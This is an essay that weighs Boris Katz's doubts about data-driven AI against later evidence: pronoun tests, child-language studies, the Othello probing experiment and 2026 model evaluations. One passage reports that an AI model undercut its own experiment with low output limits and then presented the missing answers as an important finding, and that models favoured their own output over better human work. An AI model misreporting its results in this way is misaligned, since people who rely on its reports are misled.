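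Recognising a single object is also a small part of seeing. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports that people scored between 78.5% and 86.8% on its test, depending on the group of scenes, while GPT-5 never scored above 38.2%. Newer models are much stronger on visual puzzles. In *AdaLoop* (2026), which includes jigsaws, folding and views of solid shapes, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard set and 80.6% on a set made to differ from it. The model had not practised on either set, so some of the drop may be because the second is harder.

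Katz's point that the leading networks passed information in only one direction still held in 2023, when Mayo and colleagues described most models that way. By then such models had passed 80% on ObjectNet, so the lack of backward connections was not what had held the 2019 networks back, at least in naming household objects.

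## Why did Katz doubt that more training data would bring understanding?

Katz's complaint about image recognition is part of a wider argument, which he made mainly about language. When Knight suggested that machine learning was making computers better at language, Katz agreed that the progress was dramatic but thought some of it was "inflated". He said statistical methods are very good at finding regularities, and language has many that are easy to find because people say the same things much of the time. A system that picks up these regularities can act as if it were intelligent, which Katz called "the fictitious nature of much of the current progress".

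Katz joked to the summer students that a newspaper could announce that the phone that guesses his texts now outperforms humans at knowing what he will say. He thought such a claim would be absurd. He attributed the phone's success, like high scores in object recognition and parsing, to how predictable people are.

This explains why a simple program can achieve a lot, but not what the method's limits are. Some regularities depend on facts about the world. In the sentence "She left the ice cube in the hot pan, and when she came back it had...", the most likely next word is "melted". A system that reliably predicts such words has learned something about ice as well as English. Katz did not say how much a system could learn about the world this way, and most of the disagreement about his argument is about that question.

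Siri and Alexa almost embarrassed Katz, but he was also proud that people carried in their pockets something his group had helped create. He credited GPT-2 only with local coherence, and a sample that OpenAI published in February 2019 illustrates why. It is a smoothly written news story about unicorns in the Andes, but the unicorns have four horns.

Katz also told Knight that all the ideas behind machine learning were 20 to 25 years old. That claim overlooks the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, which Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a network draw on any earlier word in a passage when it predicts the next one. Katz told the students that statistical methods in language had "reached a plateau" less than a year before OpenAI published GPT-3, a far more capable model of the same kind as GPT-2.

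### The baby and the encyclopedia

Katz compared the way researchers trained computers to putting an encyclopedia in a baby's crib and telling the baby to go and learn, which he had never seen parents do. By his account, a baby first gets to know the world by touch, then watches objects and events, and eventually hears people talk about them. Katz thought the overlap between information from different senses made learning easier. A child who hears "put the spoon on the table" may also be looking at the spoon or holding it, which helps the child work out what "spoon" means.

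Katz believed that children learn grammar, vocabulary and object recognition at the same time, although he admitted that researchers had almost no idea how. This was one reason he regretted the split between language and vision research, and he suspected the split had made the problem harder.

To show the students how quickly children learn, Katz described a four-year-old who gets a toy tractor for a birthday. Months later, on a farm, the child sees a huge machine with a different colour and different parts, and says "tractor". Katz called this "one-shot learning", which means learning from a single example.

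When a student returned to the subject, Katz conceded that the comparison was "a bit unfair". The child had already spent four years turning objects over, throwing them and picking them up, and had probably learned how their appearance changes as they move. The concession weakens the contrast with machines, because a network trained on millions of pictures can also learn a new category from a few more. But it fits Katz's account of how children learn, since the child had spent those years handling things rather than reading about them.

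### The book and the red box

Suppose a robot is helping someone pack, and the person says that a book would not fit in the red box "because it is too small". "It" must be the box, but if the person says "too big" instead, "it" must be the book. The two sentences have the same grammar, and "big" and "small" go equally well with books and boxes, so neither a parse nor a simple count of which words occur together will show what "it" refers to. The listener has to know that one thing fits inside another only if it is smaller, and then work out which object's size would explain the problem, which people do without noticing.

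Katz told Knight that such examples often rely on a deep understanding of the world that machines could not then achieve. This understanding included common sense, intuitive physics (an everyday grasp of how objects behave), an understanding of other people's beliefs and intentions, and the ability to visualise and reason about cause and effect.

In his 2015 lecture, Katz discussed a question that requires more of these abilities. Someone who saw a picture of a sporting contest had asked, "Who is winning, yellow or red?" Katz explained that answering requires knowing that this sport has winners and losers, that the colours refer to the people wearing them, that spectators in red don't count, and that the person on the floor is probably losing.

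### Learning English from captioned videos

Katz's group had tried to build a small version of the learning he described. In *Grounding language acquisition by training semantic parsers using captioned videos* (2018), Ross, Barbu and colleagues, including Katz, taught a program to turn English sentences into logical statements by showing it short videos with captions. The videos showed people performing 15 kinds of action, such as picking things up, with 20 kinds of object in 10 colours. The researchers made sure the background and the actors gave no clue to what was happening. Workers on Mechanical Turk then described the videos in their own words. The final collection had 401 videos and 1,200 captions, 720 for training, 120 for tuning and 360 for testing.

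Nobody told the program what the training captions meant. Given "The woman is picking up an apple", it proposed possible meanings, such as:

`woman(x), pick_up(x, y), apple(y)`

In words, x is a woman, y is an apple, and x is picking up y. A vision program then searched the video for a matching pair and estimated how likely the statement was to be true. Training pushed the parser towards meanings that passed this check.

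The difficulty is that "there is a person" is also true of the video, as are countless other statements. The researchers therefore discouraged the program from treating words as meaningless or giving one word too many meanings. In the final test, it had only the sentences. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of its answers that were right with the share of all the sentences it got right.

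| Training | Exactly right | At most one element wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct meanings written by people | 0.846 | 0.939 |
| Captioned videos | 0.201 | 0.591 |
| Captioned videos, checking only which objects appear | 0.046 | 0.367 |
| Captions paired with the wrong videos | 0.000 | 0.104 |

The program learned something from the videos, since the same method with the wrong videos scored close to zero. It needed to follow actions as well as objects. But it found the exact meaning of only about a fifth of the sentences, and learning from written meanings worked far better. Ross and colleagues attributed some errors to the vision program, which had trouble telling carrying a shirt from wearing one because the shirt moves with the person in both cases.

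The researchers also gave the program help that no baby gets: a list of concepts, ready-made detectors for people and objects, and 98 starter entries for the grammar. It therefore had to learn which words expressed which concepts, but not the concepts themselves. In the MIT News article *Machines that learn language more like kids do*, Katz described the experiment as part of a larger effort to understand how children make sense of so much sensory information at once.

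He recommended the same kind of effort when Knight asked for a better approach. He said AI models ought to reflect what developmental psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience already know about how people learn, and that real progress would come only when AI researchers left their offices and talked to people in those fields.

Katz's group planned to study epilepsy patients, mostly teenagers, who had electrodes in their brains before surgery. With permission, the researchers would record brain activity while the patients looked at images and heard speech. Katz hoped that discoveries about the brain would improve artificial neural networks, and that the improved networks would then help explain the brain. He answered "yes" when a student asked whether he wanted to change neural networks or replace them with an entirely different kind of model.

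### Can more training produce these abilities?

The red box example closely resembles the sentences in a standard test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. The test uses pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In one pair, the first sentence says a trophy will not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the second says "it" is too small.

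GPT-2, the model Knight asked about, had already scored 70.7% on this test, where guessing gets about 50%, according to OpenAI's February 2019 paper. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no practice on the test. GPT-3 was a much larger model that learned by the same next-word prediction, from much more text and no images. Nearly half of the test items overlapped with its training text, but leaving them out lowered the score by less than three points.

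This is the clearest test of Katz's forecast, because OpenAI changed little except the scale of training. The larger scale greatly improved performance on Katz's own example of common sense.

GPT-3 did less well on WinoGrande, a larger collection whose makers had removed items that could be solved using word associations. It scored 70.2%, while people score 94%. This suggests that some of GPT-3's success came from the associations Katz complained about. But GPT-4 did well even without many of them. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it scored 87.5% after being shown five worked examples.

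Researchers have tested other abilities on his list. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising hints and false beliefs, such as someone's belief that an object is still where they left it after another person has moved it. GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising when a speaker had been tactless by accident.

Models of 2026 can also learn in unfamiliar settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so players must work out the rules by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt says the new model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical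 physics.

Yet the same models still make odd mistakes in ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six of these models tasks from its own work and marked the results as it would an employee's. None met the standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

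*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from an earlier round that is close to what Katz had in mind. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A careful researcher would have suspected the limit first, so Astra made a mistake about cause and effect in an experiment it had set up itself.

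Epoch's standard is high, and many intelligent people would not meet it either. Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The results are good evidence that the models' judgment is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that training cannot produce common sense, since the models reason correctly about causes in a great many other cases.

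### Do children learn differently?

Katz was right on this point. *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (2026), an interview with Tal Linzen of New York University and Google on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, gives figures of about 100 million words for a child and trillions for a large language model, at least ten thousand times as many. These figures leave out everything a child sees and touches, but Katz thought this other information makes up for the shortage of words.

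Linzen's laboratory also compares how people and models read. People slow down at words they did not expect, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a model by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(word | all the words so far)

If a model processes language as people do, words with high surprisal should slow readers down. Models that predict better also match human reading times better, but only up to a point, after which further gains in prediction make the match worse. One likely reason is that a very large model is trained on so much text that it easily predicts rare names and phrases that still make a person pause.

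Some researchers train models on much less data to see what a child's experience could teach them. BabyLM, an annual contest, limits entrants to 100 million words. The 2024 contest had a category for models that learned from both images and text. The images ought to help if Katz was right about overlapping information, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' sample models. That counts somewhat against him, although captioned pictures are a poor substitute for handling real objects.

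In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported a New York University study that came closer to a child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months to train a network to match images with the words spoken nearby. When tested on picking which of four pictures matched a word, the network was right about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This supports Katz's view that sight and speech together can teach word meanings from little data. But the network used ordinary deep learning, with no special theory of how children think built in.

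Researchers at Katz's laboratory are still interested in the gap. Jacob Andreas and his group are trying to make training more efficient and more like human learning (Zewe, 2026, *Learning the language of machine learning*).

None of this shows that a machine has to learn as a child does. A baby would learn nothing from an encyclopedia because it cannot read. Katz needed a further argument to show that a very different learner, given far more text, would also fail.

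### Does understanding require experience of the world?

Even a perfect score on the pronoun tests might not have satisfied Katz. He told the students that performance alone is no evidence of how a system works, and he had said in 2015 that Watson's victory brought nobody "even an inch closer to understanding human intelligence". His account of children suggests why a machine trained only on text might produce the right words without knowing what they mean.

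Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for this view in 2020. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to reply in place of one of them. It has never seen anything the messages are about. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it had learned how words follow one another and nothing about bears or sticks. When they tried a similar message on GPT-2, its replies were useless.

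A current language model gives sensible advice about the bear, so Bender and Koller's practical prediction has failed. They could answer that the model is repeating advice people have written and still does not understand what a bear is.

The best reply comes from an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no rules and never told it that there was a board. Yet they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. So a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence can form a working model of what the sequence is about.

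Othello is far simpler than the world, and its moves fully determine the board, whereas text leaves out much about the world. Linzen's interview also covers cases where models seem to represent geometry without using it. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that prediction can never involve more than the surface of language.

Katz's own work makes it harder for him to insist that understanding requires experience. In the 2015 lecture, he proposed using language to give a vision system knowledge about the world, though he called this only a partial answer. He also said that a machine's replies or actions would indicate whether it had understood a question. START has never seen or touched anything, yet he credited it with some understanding of language. If right answers are evidence of understanding in START, they should also be evidence of it in a language model.

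Current models learn from more than text. Many also train on images, and in *Q&A*, Hinkel (2026) interviews the MIT researcher Jim Glass about models that relate text, images, video and audio. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities partly to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever works. The model can install software, test it and fix problems it detects on the screen. Robots have moved in the same direction. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes a system from Katz's laboratory in which one language model uses demonstrations to clarify an unclear request, and another decides which details should affect the robot's movements.

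These developments support Katz's advice to combine language with sight and action, but they count against his forecast that real progress would require closer work with people who study the mind and brain. Developers still train models on enormous amounts of data, much of the trial and error takes place on computers, and GPT-3 could solve most of the original pronoun problems without being trained on any pictures.
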